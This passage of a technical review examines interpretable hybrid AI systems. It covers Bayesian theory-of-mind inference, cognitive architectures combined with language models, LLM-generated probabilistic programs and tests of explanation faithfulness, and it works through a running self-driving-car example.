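where $Q$ measures how well an action serves the goal and $\beta$ how reliably people pick the better action. Suppose that stepping forward is worth 1 to someone crossing and 0 to someone waiting, and that standing still is worth the reverse. A $\beta$ of 1.4 then gives the 0.8 and 0.2 used above. With a $\beta$ of 3, they become 0.95 and 0.05, and the first step alone raises "cross" to 0.90 instead of 0.63. A system that overestimates how purposefully people move will therefore be too sure of what they want.

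Actions also depend on beliefs. A pedestrian may step out because she wrongly thinks that the car has stopped. If $s$ is the true state of the world, $o$ what the person saw and $b$ what she believes, a simple version of the calculation is

$$P(b \mid s,a) \;\propto\; \sum_{o}\sum_{g} P(a \mid b,g)\,P(b \mid o)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(g)$$

Each factor is a small, readable claim, for example that someone looking at her phone probably didn't see the car. But a programmer has to list the possible goals and beliefs and supply a number for every combination, which is impractical outside simple settings.

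### Language models as the source of the numbers

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system in which a language model both proposes hypotheses about a person's mental state and estimates how likely each action would be under them. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the person's actions how probable each hypothesis is. It came close to the best possible results on one task adapted from earlier inverse-planning research, and it did better than language models alone even when it used a small language model.

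BIP-ALM, a system from 2024, uses the same division of labor to answer questions about a person's household activity, presented as video, text or both. Its developers decided in advance which mental variables matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision too. It starts with a small model of the person and adds variables or earlier moments as long as this helps.

In one example from the AutoToM paper, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to determine whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model contains only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and gives "fresh" a probability of 0.50. The system then adds her action and her goal. If the probability that she would carry on arranging were 0.9 when she thought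 the roses were fresh and 0.1 when she thought they were damaged, the probability of "fresh" would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

AutoToM decides whether to add a variable by computing a utility:

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer (in natural units, where even odds give 0.693) and $|M|$ is the number of hidden mental variables. Kavya's first model scores −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the required −0.693. The penalty works out to 0.02 per variable, so with three variables the system would accept any answer with a probability of about 0.67 or more on a two-way question.

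This formula favors models that give more certain answers. It has no term for how well a model accounts for what the person did, which statisticians would normally use to choose between models. AutoToM can therefore select a model that is confident in a wrong answer over one that is correctly uncertain. The resulting explanation would list the variables that made the answer certain, which may not be the ones that governed the person's behavior.

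The preprint, an earlier version than the conference paper, reports these percentages of correct answers on four benchmarks, along with the average over those four and a fifth:

| System | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | BigToM | Hi-ToM | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0 | 63.6 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 33.9 | – | – | – |
| LIMP | – | 76.6 | – | – | – |
| AutoToM | 75.5 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
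| AutoToM, model specified by hand | 79.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 82.7 |

All the hybrid systems in the table use GPT-4o as their language model, so the explicit reasoning seems to help, especially when the text is long or one person reasons about another's beliefs. BIP-ALM's result on MuMA-ToM, which involves several people, shows how a fixed set of variables can limit a system. On BigToM's short stories, however, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3 without an explicit reasoning stage. On the fifth benchmark, a system designed for it scored 98.6, ahead of AutoToM's 88.3. The language models in the comparison are now old, and newer ones might need less help.

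Zhang and colleagues say the model AutoToM builds is an interpretable explanation that users can examine and diagnose. They support this with worked examples like Kavya's but report no test of the explanations. They also report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. A user can see that a likelihood of 0.8 led to the conclusion but can't see how the language model arrived at that number.

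A system can also discard some of the uncertainty in its last step. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning (2025)* likewise uses a language model to approximate action likelihoods, then selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. For the person at the curb, this would return "cross" without the 0.80 probability, which a car needs to decide how hard to brake.

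Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in this field. He describes machine theory of mind as the inverse of explainable AI because it explains humans to machines. The parameter $\beta$ in the example describes the pedestrian, and a report such as "slowing down, because the pedestrian probably wants to cross (0.8)" explains both her behavior and the car's. The report is faithful to the car's reasoning if the 0.8 estimate determined the braking, even if she was waiting for a bus.

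### ACT-R and language models

The cognitive architecture ACT-R chooses among its if-then rules, known as production rules, by their estimated usefulness. After a reward $R$, it updates the utility $U$ of the rule it used:

$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(R - U)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 5 to 6. Researchers can therefore explain a choice in ACT-R by identifying the rule it used and the past rewards that made that rule more likely to be selected.

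In *Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Systems*, Oltramari (2023) proposed using ACT-R to coordinate a neural network and a store of symbolic knowledge. The network would process raw data and pass the patterns it found to ACT-R's perceptual module. ACT-R's memory would read facts from the knowledge store and write new ones to it. The store would also have its own inference engine, because ACT-R's production rules are poorly suited to logical reasoning. In Oltramari's example, the system helps a mechanic with a car that has power but doesn't start. If the engine holds compression and the fuel system works, a rule recommends checking the spark plugs. This position paper reports no test of the system, and a first prototype was still in progress.

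*Cognitive LLMs* (2024) passes information the other way, from a cognitive model to a language model. The researchers built its system, LLM-ACTR, for manufacturing decisions. They modeled human decision-making in ACT-R, including how people learn from repeated choices, then extracted the model's intermediate representations and fed them into a language model. They report that the system makes better decisions than language models alone, and describe the result as "human-aligned and explainable".

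The claim of better decisions is plausible, but the second claim doesn't follow from the design. The language model makes the final decision, and it can use ACT-R's representations in ways that no production rule describes. An explanation that cited the ACT-R rule would describe one influence on the decision, much like an explanation that cited a rule used only in training. Mumuni and Mumuni's general claim that cognitive architectures improve explainability is easier to defend for systems in which the architecture chooses the action.

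*NL2CA (2025)* does leave the choice to production rules. A language model turns people's descriptions of their experience into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, and then into rules for a cognitive agent. A driver's remark "I always stop if someone is on the crossing" would become

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{pedestrian on crossing} \rightarrow \text{stop})$$

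where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times". The researchers examined the method in driving simulations. A person can compare each rule with the sentence it came from, which makes mistranslations easier to catch. But if the driver had said "I usually stop", this formula would be too strict. People are also not always aware of what guides their driving, so a rule can match a driver's description and still differ from what the driver does.

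### Parameters in the machine and parameters fitted to it

RTNet's threshold is built into the system. Researchers can also fit a cognitive model to the observed behavior of a finished AI system, as they would with a person. The model's parameters then have familiar names, but they were not built into the AI system.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. A player presses one of up to four buttons per round and sees red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to name the button that favors red. If there are four buttons and the first press, on button A, gives red, the probability that A is the button that favors red rises from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375. An optimal player wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, similar to the best language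 models.

The researchers then fitted a model whose parameters describe memory, strategy and bias. The memory parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the pedestrian example) sets how much old evidence counts. If it is positive, evidence from round $u$ has a weight of $e^{-\beta(t-u)}$ in round $t$, so with a value of 0.5, evidence from two rounds ago counts 37% as much as the newest. A negative value gives early evidence more weight. Allowing language models to reason at length shifted their fitted parameters toward human-like values. It improved how they drew conclusions from the evidence much more than how they chose buttons.

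This is a useful summary of behavior, but "forgetful" may be the wrong word for the cause. If a language model's prompt still contains every earlier result, the model is only giving old results less weight, whereas a person with the same parameter may have forgotten them.

Guiomar and colleagues say that their parameters describe behavior and offer hypotheses about mechanisms. They looked for evidence inside gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with public weights, and found that its activations followed the course the fitted parameters predicted. This makes the cognitive description more credible than a good fit alone would, but it doesn't establish that the model used those activations to choose a button, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answer.

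### The dispute over Centaur

The same question has caused a larger argument about Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented as "a foundation model of human cognition". They trained it further on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychological experiments. Centaur has no drift, bound or production rules that a person could read.

Critics of Centaur accept that it can predict behavior but object to what its developers conclude from this. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* calls Centaur a step toward a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanism by which people decide. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, including data that don't come from humans. A good fit therefore supports Centaur less than it supports the drift-diffusion model. That model could have failed,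 for instance if people had become faster and more accurate as the evidence got worse, whereas a very flexible network would have learned that pattern.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)* argues that researchers who compare only outputs would count a system with real cognitive processes as equivalent to one without them. It says Centaur's proponents assume, without defending it, functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. The objection is fair and may be too mild, since many functionalists care about how internal states interact and would not accept matching outputs as enough either.

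The strongest defense of Centaur is that prediction has scientific uses even without a mechanism. If Centaur predicts a set of choices well and a readable model predicts them badly, randomness in the choices can't explain the readable model's failure, so researchers know there is a pattern left to find. This is a good argument for Centaur as a tool, but it doesn't support the claim that Centaur describes human cognition, and users still have no explanation of why Centaur made a particular prediction.

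A driving system could still use a model like Centaur to predict what pedestrians will do. Such a model might forecast better than inverse planning, but it would be another black-box network supplying numbers to the reasoning layer.

### Networks and programs small enough to read

Other researchers also fit flexible models to behavior but keep them small enough to study. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar used recurrent networks with only a handful of units. These networks carry an internal state from one choice to the next. If the state is a single number, a researcher can plot how every possible value changes after a reward and after no reward, and the plot describes the network's memory completely.

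The update rule that ACT-R uses for utilities is also a classic model of how people learn the value of an option. With a learning rate of 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.4 after a reward of 0. Plotting new values against old ones gives a straight line for each outcome. If a tiny neural network fits a person's choices better and its lines are curved, the curves show where the person departs from the classic model. Researchers still have to interpret the curves, and two researchers could give the same curve different names.

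Evidence from the brain can help show whether such a network resembles the mechanism in a person or animal. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make, rather than to do the task well. The networks' activity correctly predicted qualitative features of recordings from macaques. Researchers had already reported those features, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting something new, but a match in behavior alone could not have provided it.

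Symbolic model discovery replaces the network with a short program. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs (2026)* uses AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their scores. For rock-paper-scissors, the starting program plays each move a third of the time. A rewrite might add a parameter for how often a player repeats a winning move. If the new program predicts real players better, it can become the starting point for further rewrites.

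Programs that compete on prediction can become long and tangled. A common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion, which prefers low values of

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood of the data. With 1,000 choices, an extra parameter adds 6.9, so it must raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.5 to be worth including. But ten nested conditions without a fitted parameter would add nothing to the penalty, and the paper notes that the criterion is less suited to measuring how interpretable a program is. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models (2026)* adds a check of each program's logic and regularly removes redundant parameters.

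*Toward an automated science of the mind (2026)* compares a similar method, GeCCo, with SPICE, which trains a network on human behavior and then searches for a short equation that describes it. GeCCo can produce almost any kind of model but inherits biases from its language model's training data, so it may repeatedly produce theories that psychologists have already published. SPICE depends less on existing theories but can only find equations of certain forms. Language models can also write a complete probabilistic program for a single problem, without fitting it to human data.

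A readable program can still misdescribe how people make choices, because two short programs with different steps may predict the same choices equally well, just as different readings of the concepts can produce the same labels. This matters less to someone who wants to understand a machine that runs the program. If developers fitted a program to human drivers and then used it as the car's reasoning layer, the car would decide to brake by applying the program's steps to the concepts. An engineer could rely on those steps to explain that stage even if the drivers had braked for other reasons.

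## Language models that hand a problem to a probabilistic model

A driver sees the car ahead stop at a green light and asks her car's assistant whether someone is crossing. A language model could answer directly, but she would have no good way to check how it reached its answer. It can instead translate her question into a small probabilistic program, which serves as the explanation for the answer. The model passes the program to separate software called an inference engine and reports what the engine calculates. Psychologists fit such programs to records of people's choices, but this one needs no behavioral data because the language model writes it for a single question and fills in the numbers from general knowledge.

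### One question, step by step

The language model first chooses the variables. Here they are whether a pedestrian is crossing, whether the car ahead has broken down and whether it has stopped. It then writes down how these depend on each other and how likely they are:

```
pedestrian = flip(0.2)
breakdown  = flip(0.1)
stopped    = pedestrian or breakdown
condition(stopped)
query(pedestrian)
```

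The expression `flip(0.2)` comes out true in 20% of runs. The `condition` line contains what the driver saw, and the `query` line contains what she wants to know. The simplest engine uses rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observation. Of 1,000 runs, about 280 would contain a stopped car, and 200 of those would contain a pedestrian. The answer is 200/280, or 0.71.

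The 0.2 is a guess about green lights in general. Outside a school at the end of the day, 0.5 might be more realistic, and the answer would rise to 0.91. On a road where people rarely cross, a value of 0.02 would lower the answer to 0.17.

A missing variable can matter just as much. Suppose the driver also mentioned that the stopped car's hazard lights are flashing, but the language model left this out. If the lights flash in 80% of breakdowns and 5% of other cases, the counts change as follows:

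| Pedestrian | Breakdown | Runs with a stopped car | Runs that also have hazard lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20 | 16 |
| yes | no | 180 | 9 |
| no | yes | 80 | 64 |
| **Total** | | 280 | 89 |

The answer is now 25/89, or 0.28. The hazard lights make a breakdown likely, and a breakdown would explain the stop without a pedestrian. Both programs run without errors, and the engine calculates both answers correctly. Only someone who compares the program with the question would notice that the first version omits the lights.

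The second program also keeps fewer runs, only 89, so its estimate of 0.28 would typically be off by about five percentage points. Less likely observations leave even fewer runs, so rejection sampling becomes slow when a question contains many details.

### Translating sentences for a ready-made model

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) call this division of labor "rational meaning construction" and propose it both as a theory of how people think with language and as a design for AI. In their introductory example, a friend describes a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote the tournament model themselves. It gives each player a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which sets how likely the player is to slack off in a match. Codex, an early code-writing model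 from OpenAI, translates the friend's sentences into conditions and queries.

In the story, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. The engine simulates 1,000 tournaments that fit these results. It estimates Josh's strength at a little under one standard deviation above average, and gives a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.9% chance of beating him. Then Gabe wins. If the friend has said that Josh often slacks off, the win is only weak evidence that Gabe is strong. If Josh is rarely lazy, the engine infers that Gabe is probably very strong. Laziness, like the breakdown in the driver's question, is another possible explanation for what happened.

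Codex also has to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues accept that such thresholds are arbitrary but find these values reasonable. In this model, raising the strength threshold from 60 to 70 would raise the average strength of "pretty strong" players from 72.8 to 80.5. If the explanation includes the threshold, the friend can at least object that she meant something else.

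The translation loses some of the meaning. When the friend remarks that Lio and Alex failed even as a team, she implies that they worked well together, but Codex records only that they lost. The tournament model has no variable for teamwork, so Codex could not represent this implication. The examples illustrate the idea and do not measure how often translations go wrong.

### Writing the model as well

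A ready-made model can handle only what its authors thought of. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write the whole program for each new situation. It works in stages:

1. It translates the observations and questions into code. This code can refer to functions that do not exist yet, such as one for whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
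2. It describes the relevant background knowledge in plain English, with a list of which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, and the system keeps the version to which the language model gives the best score.
3. It turns the description into a full program that defines all the missing functions.
4. An inference engine runs the program.

In the third stage, the system accepts any program that runs and returns an answer, without checking whether the code matches the description.

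The researchers tested this on short stories about tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions, for example how strong an athlete is, how much effort she put into the second match, and who would win a new one. Participants gave five guesses per question, so that the data would show how unsure they were. The three experiments differed in how much the stories left open:

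| Experiment | What the story explained | People who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variables and how they combine | 78 |
| 2 | The names of the main variables only | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus an unexpected detail that another participant had made up, such as an energy drink | 20 |

The same Llama model also answered the questions without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning in text. The programs matched people's judgments better than either method, and generally about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Their advantage was largest in experiment 3. In the biathlon, which participants knew little about, the language model did about as well alone as with programs. On its own, it tended to give too much weight to unexpected results. For example, it sometimes rated an athlete who usually won as the weaker one after a single unexpected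 loss.

The programs' answers also varied less than people's, even though each of the ten simulated participants had its own program. Individual answers were often less definite than human ones.

All these comparisons measure how closely the answers match people's, which is the right test for a theory of human thinking. They give only indirect evidence of accuracy, which is what matters to a driver who wants to know whether someone is crossing. The athletes are fictional, so there is no true strength to check the answers against, and a program could score well by making the same mistakes as people.

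The published code lets readers trace how an assumption affects a result, but not check whether the assumption is right. In one story, Kay wins the first tug-of-war match but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The program reduces an injured athlete's strength to 70% of normal. If effort is equal, an injured athlete with a normal strength of 80 then pulls at 56 and loses to a healthy one with a strength of 60. If the program reduced strength to 80% instead, the injured athlete would pull at 64 and win. The language model supplied the 70% figure, and no data support it over 80%.

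The program may have a second problem. The comment in the code says that the injury counts if it happened in any *previous* match, but the function that checks this has "inclusive" in its name, so it apparently counts the current match too. If so, the program treats Kay as already weakened in the match that Kay won, and overestimates Kay's strength. A person with some knowledge of code can find such a mistake in a program, which is an advantage over an answer without one.

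Wong and colleagues found other mistranslations by reading the programs. Sometimes the English description made the result depend on a team's average speed, but the code didn't compute an average. If the code added the speeds instead, a single rower with a speed of 70 would lose to two rowers with 50 each, despite having the higher average. The first two experiments used only teams of two, where adding and averaging always give the same winner, so predictions of who wins could not have exposed this error. The system also often mistranslated the rule that an injury affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it ready-made functions for "before" and "after". The researchers describe these errors but do not count them.

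### Factors instead of programs

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, ask less of the language model. It proposes factors that bear on a decision, and a fixed formula combines them. Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a charging station at a certain site. The language model lists factors such as traffic and grid capacity before it has seen anything about this particular site, so that details of the site cannot bias the list. It then checks which factors the site's description settles. If factor $j$ on its own gives "build" a probability of $p_j$, the combined probability is

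$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

Two factors at 0.75 each give $0.5625/(0.5625+0.0625) = 0.90$. Suppose the description does not mention a third factor, such as competition from other stations. BIRD then gives each possible value of that factor equal weight. If the outcome has a probability of 0.75 under little competition and 0.25 under strong competition, the formula gives 0.96 and 0.75, which average 0.86. The missing information therefore makes the system a little less confident, as it should.

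The values of $p_j$ start at 0.75 for a factor that supports the outcome, 0.5 for a neutral one and 0.25 for one that opposes it. The language model then rates up to 128 complete combinations of factors in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers assigned a number to each phrase (80% for "likely", 100% for "very likely"), and training adjusts the $p_j$ to fit these numbers.

The formula also assumes that both outcomes are equally likely initially. In the example, each of the two factors triples the odds of "build", taking them from 1:1 to 9:1. If only one proposed site in ten were suitable, the same evidence would take the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and the probability would be 0.5 instead of 0.9. A city that rejects most proposals would need to change this assumption, and the explanation should mention it.

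To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues used 350 pairs of conditions from a set of commonsense questions. Both conditions in a pair supported the same outcome, and people had judged which supported it more strongly or whether they were equal. A system had to give each condition a probability without seeing the other. The score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms:

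| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, reasoning in text before it states a probability | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, comparing the two conditions side by side | 0.54 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1, probabilities left at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.57 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1, adjusted probabilities | 0.59 |

BIRD scored twice as high as GPT-4 in the same setting. But GPT-4 came close when it could compare the two conditions directly, so its main weakness was in putting separate judgments on a common scale. Adjusting the probabilities raised the score by only 0.02, which suggests that most of BIRD's advantage comes from listing the factors and combining them consistently. The test checks only whether the probabilities are in the right order, so a system could pass it even if the outcomes it rates at 0.9 happen half the time.

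BIRD had mixed results when it only had to pick the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1, it scored 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the same model's written reasoning on all three datasets. With the older Llama 2, it scored 2.4 points higher on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points lower on the other two.

These figures exclude cases in which no factor matched the description. BIRD returns "unknown" for those, which usefully alerts the user that the list of factors includes nothing relevant. The user gets no such warning if one factor matches but a more important one is missing from the list, as would happen to the driver whose assistant ignored the hazard lights.

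An explicit list of factors can also help a system decide what to ask next. BIRD finds the most important factor that the description does not settle and asks about it. People preferred BIRD's questions in 52.8% of cases and a language model's in 32.8%.

### Training a model to imitate the calculation

Developers can also use a Bayesian calculation only during training. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues train a language model to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. Probabilistic programs can supply training material too, as in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

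This may well improve how a language model updates its beliefs, and it avoids running an engine for every question. But it leaves no separate calculation to inspect. A model trained this way might correctly answer 0.28 for the stopped car with hazard lights, but the driver could not look up which prior it had used or replace 0.2 with 0.5 because she is outside a school. She could only mention the school and see whether the answer changes, as with any language model. In this respect the method resembles the semantic loss, whose rules shape a network during training but play no part in its decisions.

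Some systems keep the vocabulary of belief and evidence without a formal model. In *Deliberative Reasoning Network*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a network compute an "epistemic uncertainty" for each possible answer and choose the answer with the lowest. They call this "intrinsic interpretability" because, they argue, the system's beliefs and uncertainties are themselves the explanation. But training lowers this number for correct answers and raises it for wrong ones, up to a limit, so it could work like an ordinary classifier score with the sign reversed. A user can't trace it to a prior or to the weight of a piece of evidence, as she could with the driver's program. The paper's most striking result, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 80%, comes from only ten problems, so it amounts to six more correct answers.

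### Where the explanation can fail

If the engine is exact or draws enough samples, its step is the most dependable in the system. The risks lie in the engine's input and in how the system reports the engine's output.

The translation can be wrong even though the program runs. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) points out that two programs can differ in one word and describe very different worlds, as when one uses a Poisson distribution for counts and the other a negative binomial. Suppose that an average of four pedestrians a minute use a crossing. Under a Poisson distribution, a minute with no pedestrians has a probability of about 0.02. If people arrive in bursts, as they do when a school lets out, a negative binomial with the same average might give 0.20. A car that used the Poisson distribution at such a crossing would underestimate how often it is empty.

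The paper's remedy is to fit the program to data and compare its predictions with what happened. If the two differ, the system sends the language model a diagnosis so that it can repair the program. This works for a crossing with a sensor that counts pedestrians, but not for a question about a single stopped car, because there are no data to compare with the predictions.

Researchers also use language models to translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and some error rates for these translations have been measured. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a judge model rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5 that Lean had accepted as valid code. A further review found that only one of the 25 and three of the 29 were real translation errors, or 0.5% and 1.4% of the translations Lean had accepted from each model. In the clearest case, Claude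 Opus 5.5's code compared mathematical structures using the wrong multiplication, which made the statement false.

The true rates may be higher, because the review misses about one error in six and did not cover translations the judge had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also did the first stage of the review, so it was partly checking its own work. Still, outright mistranslation by the newest models seems fairly rare in this setting. Everyday questions are probably harder, because they don't state everything that matters, as a theorem does. For a driver's question, the language model has to add factors such as breakdowns and schools itself.

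A separate risk is that the probabilities are arbitrary, even if the translation is perfect. The driver never said how often people cross at a green light, so the language model has to supply the 0.2, and it has no better grounds for that number in a program than in a sentence. The program does make it easy to try other values. If every plausible prior between 0.1 and 0.5 leads the driver to slow down, the exact number hardly matters. But with hazard lights flashing, these priors give probabilities between 0.15 and 0.61, so the decision could depend on a number that nobody has checked.

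The last risk is that a language model writing the final answer may contradict the engine's result. The engine might return 0.28, and the language model might still output that someone is probably crossing, because stopped cars usually suggest a pedestrian. The program would then accurately record a calculation that did not determine the answer. Developers can avoid this by showing the engine's number directly. BIRD similarly chooses the outcome with the higher calculated probability, and the tournament study used the engine's results as the answers.

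### What the engine adds to newer models

The comparisons above used language models that are now old. In 2025, Wong and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better at the tournament questions and also to write better programs, but they left open which improvement would be larger.

In a button game, Guiomar and colleagues (2026) compared each language model's final choice with the choice that an exact Bayesian calculation would make from the same evidence. The difference in success, which they call inference loss, is roughly the most that a perfect engine could add at that step. Extended reasoning cut this loss by 10.9 percentage points on average across the eight models tested with and without it. With extended reasoning, several of the models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. In 15-round games, the average probability that GPT-5's final choice was the right button,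 given the evidence, was 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

For a short problem with four possible answers, reasoning models now do much of what a probabilistic engine would do for them. The study did not connect any model to an engine, and this result may not hold for problems with dozens of linked variables.

Evidence gathering improved much less. Extended reasoning cut the loss from poorly chosen button presses by only 3.0 points. Every language model did worse than people on this measure, nearly all of them significantly. The best strategy in this game is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the right one. An engine could identify that button after every round, so it might help more with choosing what to find out next than with the final answer.

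An engine can make an answer easier to question even without making it more accurate. A reasoning model may write out the same calculation, with a prior of 0.2 and a result of 0.28, but the driver can't tell from the text alone whether the model's answer depended on it. If the assistant displays the engine's result, the driver can change the prior to 0.5, run the program again and get 0.61.

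## How to test whether an explanation matches the decision process

A driver can test whether the program really produced the answer by changing a prior from 0.2 to 0.5 and running the program again. If it did, the answer should change by the amount the program implies. Researchers have more systematic tests of this kind, though some people argue that hybrid systems don't need them because their explanations are faithful by construction.

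### The argument from construction

An explanation shows what determined a decision if the decision depends only on the values that the reasoning layer receives, and the explanation reports those values and the layer's steps. Stan and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they write that hybrid systems produce their reasoning traces as part of the computation, which narrows the gap between a model and its explanation.

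In the car's basic form, the decision depends only on the layer's inputs. This is not true if the rule only shaped the network during training, if a side channel also feeds the decision, or if an additional network supplies the final answer in place of the logic. It can also be false because of something outside the model. For example, an automatic brake that reacts to radar might stop the car before the rule has produced any output, and a display that cited the red light would then be wrong. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* lists as an open research problem how to determine, in general, when a guarantee about one component extends to the whole system, including the software around it.

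The claim that the explanation reports the layer's inputs and steps is usually stated too loosely. A large circuit has too many steps to display, so users see only some of them. Users also see names that a developer gave to the inputs. For example, the layer receives 0.9 in a position that a developer named "red light". The argument therefore proves only that a value of 0.9 in this position led to "stop" under the rule. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* similarly describes such explanations as faithful to the symbolic computation, but adds that they do not explain how the network produced its symbols.

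An explanation can therefore be right about the inference and wrong about something else:

| What the car does and reports | Faithful inference step | Correctly named inputs | Complete formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at a red light: "red light" | yes | yes | yes, for this scene |
| Stops for a pedestrian at a green light: "red light" | yes | no | yes, for this scene |
| Drives into an ambulance's path: "no red light, no pedestrian" | yes | yes | no |
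| Stops at a red light: cites a rule that it used only in training | no | yes | yes, for this scene |

The ambulance case differs from the others because the explanation accurately describes how the car decided. The car drove on because it found neither of the two things in its rule. The fault lies with the people who left ambulances out of the rule, and the explanation helps to locate that fault. But no check of the inference can reveal what is missing from the rule.

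### Removing the cited evidence

The simplest test deletes whatever the explanation cites and runs the system again. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for this in 2020. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the decision given all the evidence $x$, and let $r$ be the part that the explanation cites:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

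Comprehensiveness is high if the decision collapses without the cited evidence. Sufficiency is low, somewhat confusingly, if the cited evidence is enough on its own. With 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the probability of "stop" is 0.92, and two possible explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | "Stop" without the cited concept | "Stop" with only the cited concept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
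|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because of a red light" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| "because of a pedestrian" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The test clearly supports the red light as the explanation. But it changes only the numbers that enter the reasoning layer, so it confirms the part of the explanation that was least in doubt.

Painting over the red light in the image tests whether a detector's name matches what it detects. The two systems gave the same explanation with the same confidence, but one detector responds to the lit lamp and the other to brake lights. With the lamp painted over, the first detector's output might fall from 0.9 to 0.05, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.24 and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.68. The second detector still outputs 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0.

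Removing an input can have little effect on a decision even when that input was reason enough for it. If a car sees a red light and a pedestrian, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of "stop" is 0.998. Deleting the red light lowers it only to 0.95, so an explanation that cites the red light gets a comprehensiveness of 0.05. The score is low because the pedestrian was also reason enough to stop, and someone who looked only at this score would wrongly reject the explanation.

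It is also unclear what removing a concept means. Setting "red light" to 0 represents certainty that there is no red light. To represent uncertainty instead, one could enter the share of all images that contain a red light. If that share is 0.3, the probability of "stop" becomes 0.44 and comprehensiveness drops from 0.72 to 0.48. Editing images raises a similar problem. A lamp covered with a patch of gray paint looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because of the paint.

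Jamalifard and colleagues ran a test of this type on their fatigue detector, though their aim was to measure how much each concept contributed to accuracy. They set each of the four concepts to zero in turn. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points without prefrontal activity and by 0.9 without the concept that combines eye and brain data. It rose by 0.3 points without gaze stability and by 1.3 without eye-movement dynamics, the concept that correlated most strongly with fatigue (0.86). All four changes are much smaller than the 12-point standard deviation across participants.

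A concept can track fatigue closely even if removing it barely affects the system's accuracy. The system's rule for eye-movement dynamics is that fatigue is likely when the value is high, yet on average the rule fired slightly less strongly on fatigued samples than on alert ones. These results give little support to an explanation that cites eye movements, but they don't refute it. If removing a concept turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same even though 20 decisions had depended on the concept. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare individual decisions before and after the removal.

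### Changing the input

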